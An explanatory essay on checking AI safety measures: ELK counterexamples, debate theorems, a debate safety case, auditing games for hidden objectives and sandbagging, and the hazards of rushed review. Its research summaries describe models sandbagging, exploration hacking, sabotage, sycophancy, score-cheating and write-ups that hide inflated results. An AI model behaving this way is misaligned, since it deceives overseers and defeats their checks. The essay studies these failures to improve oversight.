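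| Situation | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar takes the diamond in full view of the camera | No | No | No |
| The AI swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

Training includes only situations like the top two, where the reporters agree, so it gives no reason to prefer the honest one. If people label even a few examples wrongly, training will favour the human simulator, because the simulator copies their mistakes. A payment agent trained this way to answer "Did the money reach the plumber?" might learn to say whatever the customer would believe.

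The builder can respond by asking a trusted person to operate the vault, fool other people and record what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would then get some training examples wrong. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates a very careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. This reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator, but would still be fooled by a trick based on physics that no person knows. If the builder then uses AI assistants to teach people the physics, the breaker can answer that teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

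A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. This prevents arguments over borderline cases.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center opened the game to the public. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a method of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that survived every counterexample published so far. A prize therefore meant that the breaker needed a new idea, not that the problem was solved. The centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, none above $20,000. Including 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, it paid out $274,000. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Holden Karnofsky would also have won $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on the centre's board.

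Much the same counterexamples defeated many of the proposals:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening, even when the video is the same | The reporter uses the predictor's internal numbers like dice, to choose among situations that fit the video |
| Penalise reporters that contain a usable model of what people believe | The reporter contains such a model in a scrambled form that nobody can reuse |
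| Reward answers that help another AI with its task | The reporter hides useful information in its choice of words |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so a small change, such as adding "not", reverses the meaning |
| Let the reporter use only a few of the predictor's internal numbers | Working out what people will believe can take fewer numbers than working out the truth |

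Most proposals resembled ideas the centre had already considered, which is some evidence that the obvious ideas don't work. But the centre set the problem, played the breaker and judged the results, and it acknowledged that its standards had shifted slightly during the contest.

The method is also very strict. Nobody showed that real training would produce a human simulator, and Christiano and his co-authors wrote that even some of the simplest approaches had not been thoroughly explored. They focused on the worst case because a method that works for AI of human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. When the Alignment Research Center later published the mathematics behind its heuristic arguments, it called the topic central to its approach to the problem.

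### What the debate theorems establish

A proof can rule out counterexamples that nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. Researchers have tried to write such proofs for AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The aim is for the person to reach the right verdict about work she could not have checked alone.

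Suppose debater A has added up 1,024 payments and debater B disputes the total. A states the running total after 512 payments. B says which half contains the mistake, and they do the same with that half. After ten halvings a single addition remains, and the judge checks it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that methods like this also work for tasks that involve human judgement, such as deciding whether a medical study has a serious flaw. In one version, A writes out all T steps of the work, B disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters' work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements stays constant. An honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

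People don't always judge the same question the same way, so another theorem treats each judgement as partly random. A number K measures how sensitive the final answer is to these judgements. If the probabilities of the individual judgements change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². The correct side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, so the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

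With the constants printed in the 2023 paper, the judge would need about 20 million samples of human judgement even if K is 1. The researchers also proved this theorem in Lean for a slightly different version of the protocol, and they advise readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the Lean ones. Anyone who wanted to use the result would have to read the Lean statement, as the bank's engineer read the theorem about the guard.

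The theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that people could in principle read and check every step of the argument. They also assume that those judgements are a sound standard. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, the debater that shares their mistake may win.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors used two debaters because the main theorems about checking a single untrusted system do not hold when the work depends on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient methods for such work that need only one system.

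### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can win if it makes an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose x is a 600-digit product of two secret 300-digit primes. A fast test can show that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Debater A claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Debater B knows from the fast test that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which. B has a one in ten chance of guessing correctly, and would have to keep guessing correctly for about 300 rounds to reach the factor.

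This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments. The 2023 theorems avoid it by requiring A to write out the complete argument in a form people could check. A can't do that for 10^300 possible factors, but an honest debater also can't write out every detail of a very large piece of work.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task. A, the prover, still divides its claim into parts, but B, the estimator, only gives a probability for each part. A then chooses a part and bets that B's probability is too high or too low. In the example, B can give each of the ten claims a probability of 90 per cent. If A picks one at random and bets "too low", it has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. To gain on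 average, A would have to be able to locate the factor. A also gets a reward at the start for agreeing with B's estimate of the original claim, but B has run the fast test and gives "x is prime" a probability near zero.

Their main theorem has two parts. Here d is the number of levels of argument, ρ measures how much errors in the parts can affect the whole, and η is an allowance that B can reduce by computing more:

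```
A is honest and its argument is stable:
    A's average payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever B does

A uses any strategy at all, and B responds well:
    A's average payoff ≤ P(A's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η
```

On average, a prover that often gives wrong answers gets a lower payoff than an honest one with a stable argument, so training for higher payoffs should favour honesty. The judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

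"Stable" means that small errors in the parts have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority would require reversing about 50 of the 200, and ρ is 4. If an argument needs all 300 of its steps to be true, one error ruins it, and ρ is 300. B can defeat such an argument by doubting each step slightly, even when every step is correct. The method therefore rejects some true conclusions, which makes it less useful but not unsafe. Mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, and Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate the rest.

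Even a stable argument may give only a weak training signal. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096 of a point. The proved limit on B's work also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. This factor grows from 64 for two parts to about a billion for ten.

The original preprint had a mistake in this theorem, its main result, because it defined stability in terms of the wrong kind of probability. The three original authors, all specialists, missed the error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are also specialists, found it by working through the proof. They corrected it and are now co-authors.

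### From a theorem to a safety case

A developer who used debate would still have to argue that the resulting model was safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines such an argument. It concerns an AI research agent that could sabotage an AI company's work, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. The company then resets the data centre.

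The argument has four main claims, and proof would support only parts of two:

| Claim | Part to prove | Part to test or judge | Part with no good evidence yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the model to debate about as well as it can | Good strategies exist that don't need excessive computation | Further training brings little improvement | The model has not avoided strategies that it did not want training to reinforce |
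| 2. A model that debates this well is rarely wrong | Debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive debate | Human judges have no large systematic biases | Small errors don't change the answers of the exhaustive debate |
| 3. The model stays this accurate in use | None | The company keeps training it on its new work, and does so often enough | None listed |
| 4. The remaining mistakes can't cause a disaster | None | The offline data centre limits what the model can do | None listed |

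The most serious gap is in the support for the first claim. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the model tries. If a model always withholds a certain strong counterargument to keep people from learning of it, training can't reward the model for using it. The scores may then level off as if the model were playing as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues call this "exploration hacking" and write that they do not yet know how to rule it out robustly.

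The exhaustive debate in the second claim is an imaginary debate that covers every possible argument and counterargument. Even that could reach false conclusions. A debater might use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice. The payment agent's case had this problem with the word "read". Some true claims may also be impossible to defend by argument, such as an experienced researcher's hunch about which experiment will work.

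The fourth claim has to allow for the worst possible mistakes. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions in a run and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, it makes ten mistakes. Buhl and colleagues assume that a hostile and competent planner could have chosen all ten. They therefore restrict the argument to a setting where a few bad decisions do little damage, which excludes an agent that could empty a bank account with one payment.

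Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had little or no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument based on debate. Their outline of such an argument does avoid the late start that Feakins and colleagues criticise, because the argument determines how to train the model and where to use it.

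### Auditing games

People can also test auditing, the search for hidden flaws in a model. In an auditing game, a "red team" plants a flaw in a model and a "blue team" tries to find it. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can score the blue team.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found it. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data, which suggests that an auditor's access matters, though one failure can't show how much.

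AI auditors can play a game like this repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas people can play only once because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator solved the same game in 13 per cent of its attempts and tended to fix on an early guess. When another system combined the findings of many investigators, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used this game while developing the investigator, so the success rate might be lower on a new game.

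A good auditor must also clear innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team of three or four people examined five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on some tests. The team first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It caught one sandbagger but missed the other, and it accused all three innocent models. It then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could train the models on a few correct answers. This exposed the second sandbagger, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

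More encouragingly, the same experiment found that training on a single correct answer was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. This training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it didn't reliably identify sandbaggers, but a developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to identify them.

Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two models that were not saboteurs. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits used these conversations to identify all five models correctly within two hours. The AI auditor had correctly flagged many of the conversations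 that showed sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them, so its own reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

Five models are too few to measure a success rate. An auditor who is right 55 per cent of the time would get all five right about one time in twenty. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench* (2026), with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

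The games had these results:

| Game | What the auditors had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues: one model with a hidden objective | Four human teams with different access | 3 of 4 teams found it |
| Anthropic: the same model | One AI investigator, with tools to study its internal states and training data | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic: the same model | Many AI investigators, with combined findings | 42% of attempts |
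| Taylor and colleagues: two sandbaggers, three innocent models | 160 person-hours, no training | 1 of 5 models correct |
| Taylor and colleagues: the same models | 80 more person-hours, with training | 2 of 5 models correct |
| Treutlein and colleagues: three open saboteurs, two innocent models | One person with an AI auditor, two hours | 5 of 5 models correct |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: 56 models with planted behaviour | An AI investigator with ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
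| Sheshadri and colleagues: the same models | The same investigator with the best tool | 58.0% of attempts |

The best tool in AuditBench used another model to write many varied prompts for the model being tested, without examining its internal states. Tools that did examine internal states helped with some of the easier models, but one that tried to push them towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent. Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, ignored or misread. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a current model might make better use of the tools.

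AuditBench makes the auditor's task easier in two ways. The investigator can make up to ten guesses and succeeds if one is right. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the investigator cannot wrongly flag a model that has none. In the sandbagging game, that mistake lowered the blue team's score more than any other.

The results also depended heavily on how training put the flaw into a model. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models, but on the hardest group it did little better than with ordinary chat. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained the models directly to underperform, which may make the behaviour harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident. A model that worked out its own reasons to sandbag might reveal them in its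 written reasoning, or might adapt to whatever the auditors tried.

### Re-testing by outsiders

In a well-known 2018 re-test of published methods, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences meant to protect image classifiers against slightly altered pictures. A leading machine-learning conference had just accepted all nine. None came with a proof, but their inventors had tested them against attackers who knew how the defence worked. The three researchers completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh.

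The inventors had reported good results because the attacks they tried missed the remaining weaknesses. The conference's reviewers had judged the papers, but breaking a defence takes much longer than reading about it. Later re-tests of published defences for language models also found that many protect much less than reported.

An inventor who has spent a year on a defence wants it to work and may stop looking for attacks once the familiar ones fail, whereas an outsider can make a reputation by breaking it. The re-test left out defences with a proof of local robustness. For a method without a proof, the lack of a successful attack is only as convincing as the effort skilled people have put into finding one.

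In 2026, how much outside checking alignment research gets depends heavily on how it is published. The 2023 debate paper was peer reviewed and appeared at a major conference in 2024. Much other work appears as preprints or on company blogs, where criticism is open to anyone but not required. Chen, Li and Xun could correct the prover-estimator theorem because the whole argument was written out. Experiments are harder to check because other researchers also need the models and the data.

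Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and investigator, and Taylor and colleagues released their models and some of the records. Both groups built on Llama 3.3, a 2024 model whose weights anyone can download. Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on records of Anthropic's internal work, which makes their test more realistic but means outsiders can't repeat it. So the experiments that are easiest to repeat tend to use models well behind the ones people most want to know about.

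The field is also small. Irving helped to invent debate and co-authored both sets of theorems and the safety case outline. Marks co-authored the 2025 auditing game and all three later studies by Taylor, Treutlein and Sheshadri. Several papers with overlapping authors are not several independent checks, although the overlap is no sign of bad work and the papers openly describe their weaknesses. A bank considering a supplier's training method should therefore ask who has tried to break it, what access they had, and whether any of them wanted to succeed.

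## What happens when checking is rushed or skipped

Skilled people may need weeks or months to find out whether a safety measure works, but AI has made it quick and easy to propose one. In her plan for ARIA, Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to verify it has not kept pace. She expects the same gap in many areas of science and engineering. When proposals arrive faster than reviewers can examine them, a company can let them queue, check only some, or check all of them less carefully.

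### How haste changes what gets accepted

Suppose reviewers receive 100 proposed safety measures, of which 10 are sound. If they work carefully, they accept 95 per cent of the sound ones and reject 90 per cent of the flawed ones. On average they accept 9.5 sound measures and 9 flawed ones, so about 51 per cent of what they accept is sound. If they rush and reject only 50 per cent of the flawed ones, they accept 45 flawed measures, and only about 17 per cent of what they accept is sound. A company relying on these reviews may not notice the drop, because approving about three times as many measures looks like progress.

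| Sound proposals per 100 | Flawed ones caught | Proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 18.5 | 51% |
| 10 | 50% | 54.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 90% | 11.7 | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 50.9 | 4% |
| 10 | 90%, then 90% of the rest in a second review | 9.9 | 91% |

A large number of weak proposals can do as much damage as hasty reviewing. If proposals become so easy to write that only 2 in 100 are sound, 84 per cent of those that careful reviewers accept will still be flawed. A second review helps a great deal, and the second team need only read the 18 or so proposals that the first team accepted. But the 91 per cent figure assumes that the two teams make mistakes independently.

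AI also strengthens the incentive to cut checking short. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of them for checking. Halving the checking saves a tenth of the time. If AI then does the other 80 days' work a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, and halving the checking saves nearly half. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply the law to AI research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

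Competition adds to the pressure. Suppose two suppliers of payment agents share a market worth £100 million. Each can release its agent now or check it for three months first. If they release at the same time, they get £50 million each. If one releases earlier, it gets £80 million and the other gets £20 million. An unchecked agent costs its supplier an average of £10 million in repairs and compensation, and costs customers another £40 million that they never recover. A supplier's earnings, in millions of pounds, are then:

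| | Rival checks | Rival skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier checks | 50 | 20 |
| Supplier skips the check | 70 | 40 |

Each supplier earns £20 million more by skipping the check, whatever its rival does. If both skip it, each earns £40 million, less than if both had checked. Under a law that made suppliers pay for their customers' losses, a supplier that skipped the check would earn £30 million if its rival checked and nothing if its rival also skipped, so each would do better to check whatever the other did.

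### The Nimrod safety case

Checking can also fail without pressure from a competitor. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct, most likely after an overflow during mid-air refuelling. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the design flaws behind the fire had existed for years and that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

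The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the safety case. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was in both groups. BAE still gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job.

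Two other organisations should have noticed. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports. Officially, three organisations had handled the safety case, but each relied on someone else to check it, so the extra reviews added almost nothing.

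The summary says that BAE rushed the safety case, yet *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) says it took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Even when documents take years to produce, their review can be rushed. These documents were signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers who maintained the aircraft took no part, and few of them knew the safety case existed.

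The inquiry traced the carelessness partly to the defence logistics organisation's effort to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. Many people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, since the refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and the air force had begun to use the ageing aircraft much more intensively. Later guidance for British military aircraft, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the pitfalls of safety cases that draws on the Nimrod case.

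### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests generally looked good and that a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concern, and OpenAI decided to release the update.

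The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update, which took about a day.

The sycophancy arose partly because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its trials with users relied on the same kind of rating, which made them a weaker check, because a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well in them. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on such ratings. OpenAI had also tested the changes one at a time, and believes that several changes that looked beneficial separately may have combined to cause the sycophancy.

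A company can't cancel every release that makes somebody uneasy, but OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers.

### The queue of unchecked bugs

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, and outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that progress in software security is now limited by how fast people can verify, report and repair flaws, rather than by finding them.

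A little over five months later, the reviewers had got through far more work and were further behind. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives the figures for 2 November, which also include findings by other Claude models:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Found to be real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |
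| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |

The firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day between those dates. At that rate they would need more than three years to review the rest, even if Claude found nothing new.

Over 90 per cent of the reviewed candidates were real, but Help Net Security points out that the first 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the rest may be worse. Of eight flaws in published advisories that Mythos had rated "Critical", only one kept that rating after review. In one case the model had missed that an attacker would already need a privileged password-like credential. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared a larger set of ratings. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave 51.3 per cent those ratings. Garrity's employer sells information about vulnerabilities,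 but anyone can repeat his count from Anthropic's published records.

Anthropic could shorten its queue by sending every finding straight to the maintainers unchecked. It has sent 3,225 findings that way, some because maintainers asked for unchecked reports. This moves the work of checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Several told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

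Slow checking also has drawbacks. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had repaired before Anthropic reported them, so checking them was largely wasted effort. If somebody else can find a flaw while it waits to be checked, an attacker can also find it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

People who check bug reports have a great advantage because they can run the program and see whether it misbehaves. AI companies hope to hand much of alignment research to AI, so it is very important whether reviewers of that research have a similar advantage.

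Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended this plan in 2022 by arguing that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Shoppers can compare products they could never make, and a scientist can review a paper in far less time than it took to write. If the same is true of alignment research, people could let AI systems produce it and keep only the good parts. They could also train AI systems to help review it.

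John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputed the general claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one, arguing that it rests on a biased choice of examples. The best-known examples come from NP, a class of mathematical problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. As a counterexample, he noted that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

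A reviewer can avoid the problem in this example as a gatekeeper does, by accepting only programs that come with a proof. But nobody knows how to prove a claim such as "this training method makes models honest". Wentworth's other objection is harder to answer. People who don't understand a problem well are poor judges of the work they commission on it, and nobody yet understands alignment well.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a position between these two in 2025. He thinks the difficulty of evaluation depends on the kind of research. Other people can repeat experimental work, as in ordinary science, and see whether a method improves a measurement. Conceptual work, such as an argument about how a much more capable system would behave, is harder to judge because experts disagree and no experiment settles the matter soon. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to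 develop better ways of evaluating the rest. Reviewers can also examine how an AI system reached a result, as well as the result itself. This plan requires the experimental work to be trustworthy, since a deceptive system could start by misleading people there.

Even if Leike is right, work that is easy to check can still pile up. Suppose a proposal takes a tenth as long to check as it takes a person to write, so one reviewer can keep up with ten authors. If AI makes the authors a hundred times faster, each author will need ten reviewers. The queue at Anthropic grew even though bugs are among the easiest things to check.

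### What AI-produced research looks like so far

AI agents doing research have done best on problems with a score. In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, a small model labelled training data for a larger one, and the task was to get the larger model to perform as well as it would have with correct labels. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the small model's performance and that ideal, according to the summary *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*. The best human result was 23 per cent, though the people were only adjusting existing methods. Some agents found ways to cheat on the score, and limiting the number of times they could submit an answer only made them more strategic.

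*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extends the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Its comparison group was 28 people who had each published on the failure in question. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The study didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, so a developer who adopted one of these methods early in training would have to measure the behaviour again at the end.

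A score can overstate a model's ability if nobody checks that its successes were genuine. METR (2026) estimated the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. An evaluator who looked only at whether the model passed each test would have overestimated this length more than twentyfold.

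The research group Epoch AI set a harder task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique, gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time, and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, and Fable's brought no real improvement.

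Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. This makes a useless method look useful, because if scores vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. Both models had noted in their records that this would inflate their results, but Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol left them out. Both also presented old ideas as new. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check every result carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using AI.

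In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment. Each agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. The agents did all the programming and experiments without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed.

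Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the grading. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against those claims. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

These experiments partly support both sides of the argument. Reviewers did find the faults, which supports Leike. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, and Kapoor and Narayanan say their team needed over a hundred hours to analyse the agents' records. Few reviewers have that much time or knowledge. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

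AI reviewers might relieve the shortage. The agents repeatedly submitted their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which rejected every one and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. Kirgis and colleagues see a possible gap between the ability to judge research and the ability to produce it, but add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. For the acceptance calculation, the experiment suggests a high catch rate but doesn't measure how many sound papers would pass. An outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

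The sample is two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Newer models may do better. At present, though, the research that AI does well is the kind that people can score, and the main uncertainty about alignment is whether the scores measure the right thing.

### The case against waiting

Delay can cause harm that a reviewer may not see. While a useful safeguard waits for approval, people go without its protection. Similarly, Ammann argues that when verification falls behind, society suffers security failures it could have prevented and goes without useful systems that nobody trusts enough to adopt. A single careful company may also lose customers and influence to less careful rivals.

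Some faults appear only in use. OpenAI's tests and trials missed the sycophancy, which became apparent after two days of public use. OpenAI concludes that its evaluations will never catch everything and that real use shows what matters to people. Designers can also learn from putting a partial safeguard into use, because attackers will try things that reviewers didn't think of.

The strength of this argument depends on what happens when the measure fails. Suppose a bank's customers lose £100,000 a month to fraud, and a new filter has an 80 per cent chance of working. If it works, it will prevent 60 per cent of the losses. Three more months of review would raise the chance of it working to 95 per cent, but the delay would give up an expected £144,000 of prevented fraud. If a faulty filter does nothing, the bank would need 16 months of slightly better results to make up for the delay, so it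 should probably start now. But if a faulty filter would block rent payments and cause £2 million of harm, the review would prevent an expected £300,000 of harm, and the bank should wait.

Learning from use also requires someone to notice the failure and be able to reverse it. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o within a day. In the Nimrod's case, the people responsible had not recognised the danger in 30 years of flying, and the crew could not put out the fire. If a model hid its misbehaviour, its developers would not learn of the problem until it was too late to withdraw the model.

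### Releasing in stages and slowing down

Staged release can reveal some faults through real use while limiting the harm they do. Suppose the bank has a million customers and offers the payment agent to 1,000 of them first. If a fault affects one customer in 200, the bank will almost certainly see it, and about five customers will be harmed instead of 5,000. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the first group. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an early phase for volunteers. Such a phase can still miss a fault that users enjoy, unless someone looks for it.

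It also helps to state the conditions for stopping before anyone knows the results. OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability based on testers' judgements, even when the numbers look good. The bank could decide in advance to suspend its agent if two customers lose money to fraud in a week. After a launch, when managers have promised the product to customers, they will find it easier to dismiss two cases as a coincidence.

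Fixing the review time in advance keeps people from shortening it, but only if nobody involved can waive it. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but let a subordinate AI reviewer shorten this if it judged the exploration sufficient. One agent got approval to start writing after five hours. The company also has to limit what it sends for review, or make it quicker to read. Haddon-Cave recommended short, plain documents, written with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. This advice is more useful now that AI can write a thousand pages overnight.

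A company can apparently slow down one stage of training while its research as a whole speeds up. In September 2026, Cotra wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Some researchers and industry leaders wanted to slow AI development as a whole. Yet in early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, as Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. From her reading of METR's study of the company, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

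Cotra wants companies to keep slowing down voluntarily where safety requires it, and says they could do more. She thinks a lasting reduction in risk will probably require shared technical standards for every developer, including those in other countries. In the example of the two suppliers, such a standard would remove the extra £30 million that either could earn by releasing three months before the other.
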